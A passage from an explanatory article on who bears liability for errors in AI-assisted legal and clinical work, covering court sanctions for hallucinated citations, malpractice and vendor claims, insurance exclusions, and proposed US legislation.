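The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), a precedential order suspending two immigration lawyers from practice before the court for six months, is the fullest recent statement on this question. A lawyer commits the breach by signing and filing the document, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a program produced the error. The firm had banned generative AI and told its unlicensed brief writers to check their citations, but no licensed lawyer had read the cases. The ban did not help the two lawyers, and their repeated denials increased their punishment.

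The court also warned that inaccuracies may do more harm in the long run than invented cases, because a quick check often misses them. It wrote that a competent lawyer "must also read and reason", as quoted in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. This requirement rules out the most attractive use of a citation detector, deciding which cases nobody needs to read.

Two lawyers have tried to blame their checking tools. In *Smith v. Athena Construction Group, Inc* (2025), in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., all nine citations in a brief were faulty. The lawyer who wrote the brief at first said he suspected that the writing aids Grammarly and ProWritingAid had inserted errors and that Lexis+ AI had failed to catch them, according to Law360's *Atty Sanctioned For 'Reckless' AI Use In DC FCA Case* (2025). The judge found him reckless for not checking the citations himself and ordered him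 to pay the other side's fees. His co-counsel, one of whom had signed the brief, had not checked the citations either but were not sanctioned.

The second case, *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, ended much worse. The lawyer Steven Feldman filed a brief in which 14 of about 60 cited cases did not exist. He said he had run it through vLex, then Paxton AI, then AI again, and that these checks had introduced errors he mistook for corrections. Judge Failla did not believe him and concluded that AI had invented the cases. Because Feldman kept filing false citations after warnings, she entered default judgment against his client in February 2026.

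Neither lawyer had read the cases, so neither ruling decides what happens to a lawyer who used a well-tested checker and also made a real effort. Such a lawyer would have a better chance of avoiding punishment. In *Flycatcher*, the judge had to find subjective bad faith before imposing sanctions, and a record of careful checking is evidence against bad faith. In *Smith*, the standard was recklessness, which generally means acting despite a known risk. Under that standard, a checker's label could hurt the lawyer's defense, because a lawyer who knows that the checker misses half of all wrong pincites would have difficulty denying that they knew the risk.

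The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) leaves some room for validation evidence, because it accepts that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is not binding, but state bars and courts often consult such guidance. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool's summaries on a sample of contracts may not need to read every contract. For court filings, however, the opinion tells lawyers to review the output, including the citations, before submitting it. The Bar Examiner's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* describes uncritical reliance on such output as "almost certainly malpractice".

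Using a trusted database doesn't remove the duty. In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), the Northern District of California applied it to false authority from any source, including Westlaw. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that a federal court in Oregon did recommend checking citations with a reliable service. It also describes an Oregon case showing that a firm may avoid sanctions by being frank with the court.

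Penalties vary widely. Loudon (2026) reports that a New York appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $8,000 and his firm $2,500. In *Whiting*, each lawyer faced $15,000 in punitive sanctions, on top of more than $30,000 in the other side's fees, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. Steptoe describes a Mississippi case in which both sides cited invented authorities and the judge removed all four lawyers. Missing an opponent's fabrications can also be costly. The ABA Journal reports that in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California court imposed a $10,000 sanction but refused to award fees to the other side, which had not alerted the court to the fakes.

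### Can the client recover the loss?

Sanctions are paid to the court, a public fund or the other side, so a client who lost because of a bad brief has to sue for malpractice to recover the loss. The client must prove that the lawyer owed them a duty, was negligent and caused the loss. Proving causation usually requires a trial within a trial, in which the client shows that they would have done better with a competent brief.

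If a judge ignored one fake case among 60 and ruled on the merits, the client may have lost nothing. The link between the filings and the client's loss is clearer when the filings ended the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the client in *Flycatcher* would now have to consider suing the lawyer. In April 2026, Alabama's Supreme Court threw out an appeal over hallucinated citations (Berg, 2026, *Alabama Justices Toss Case Over Atty's AI-Hallucinated Briefs*). Even in these cases, the client would need to show that the defence or appeal had a real chance of succeeding.

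Suing the checker's vendor is harder still. The client has no contract with the vendor, and neither product liability law in most US states nor the EU directive covers purely financial losses. The law firm has a contract, but software terms commonly disclaim any promise of accuracy and cap damages at a few months' or a year's fees. The firm can't easily pass that disclaimer on to its client, because American ethics rules forbid lawyers to limit malpractice liability in advance unless the client has independent legal advice. A vendor's published recall figure could still help the firm's case if the figure was false and the firm relied on it.

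### Indemnities and insurance

A hospital could ask the detector's maker for an indemnity, a promise to cover the hospital's losses, if the detector performs worse than its label states or the maker changes it without notice. Records vendors have often demanded the opposite. In 2009, the researchers Ross Koppel and David Kreda described "hold harmless" clauses that shifted liability for software faults to hospitals and clinicians.

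A liability cap can make an indemnity nearly worthless. If a detector costs $150,000 a year, the contract caps the maker's liability at one year's fees, and the warfarin patient settles for $2 million, the hospital pays $1.85 million. The cap binds the hospital but generally not the patient, who never agreed to it and can still sue the maker.

Insurance may not cover the losses from a missed error. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A hospital's malpractice policy is separate and may still cover a clinician's mistake, but managers should check with the insurer before relying on a detector. Many lawyers' policies exclude court sanctions, so a lawyer may have to pay those personally even if the insurer covers the client's claim.

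Some insurers now sell cover for AI that underperforms. Armilla launched one such policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025. Such a policy needs an agreed performance baseline and a way to measure any decline, which a validation study and regular audits would provide. Insurers could end up checking a detector's label more strictly than anyone else, because they would lose money if it were wrong.

### Who should bear the loss?

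The simplest proposal is to leave liability with the professional who signs. This is roughly the current rule for lawyers, and it works reasonably well for citations because anyone with access to the case can check them by reading it. It works badly in a hospital that bought a detector to save time, because the pharmacist has no quick way to verify an unflagged line and may have had no say in choosing the software.

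Strict liability for makers would compensate more patients and reward makers for building better detectors. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would move partway towards this by treating AI systems as products under federal law and restricting contract terms that waive a developer's liability. But every detector misses some errors, and the maker did not write those errors. A maker that has to pay for every miss can protect itself by flagging almost everything, which would make the detector useless to pharmacists. A court could avoid this by asking whether the detector performed as well as the maker claimed on its label, but the maker would then no longer be strictly liable for every miss.

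Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, takes nearly the opposite approach. It would protect AI developers from civil liability for errors when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products, if the developers publish details of how the models work and where they fail. This would give developers a strong reason to publish sensitivity for each error type. But the bill sets no minimum accuracy, so a developer could disclose that its detector misses half of all wrong doses and leave the professional liable for them. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

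Another option is to make the hospital pay the patient and let it recover what it can from its vendors. The patient would not have to work out which of four defendants caused the error. The hospital is also the only defendant that can test the detector on its own drafts and decide how staff use it. Large hospitals could probably manage this, but one large claim might close a small rural hospital.

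A no-fault fund would spread the cost further. The United States has one for vaccine injuries, paid for by a small tax on each dose, and a similar tax on clinical AI could compensate patients without a finding of blame. Oddly, though, a patient harmed by a dosing error in an AI-drafted prescription would receive money from the fund, while a patient harmed by the same error from a physician would have to sue.

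Finally, the maker could guarantee the sensitivity on its label and pay when the detector falls short at a particular hospital. Payment would then depend on something the maker controls and the hospital can audit. However, one patient's injury cannot show whether sensitivity has fallen from 75% to 60%, so the patient might have to wait months while a small hospital collected enough errors to tell.
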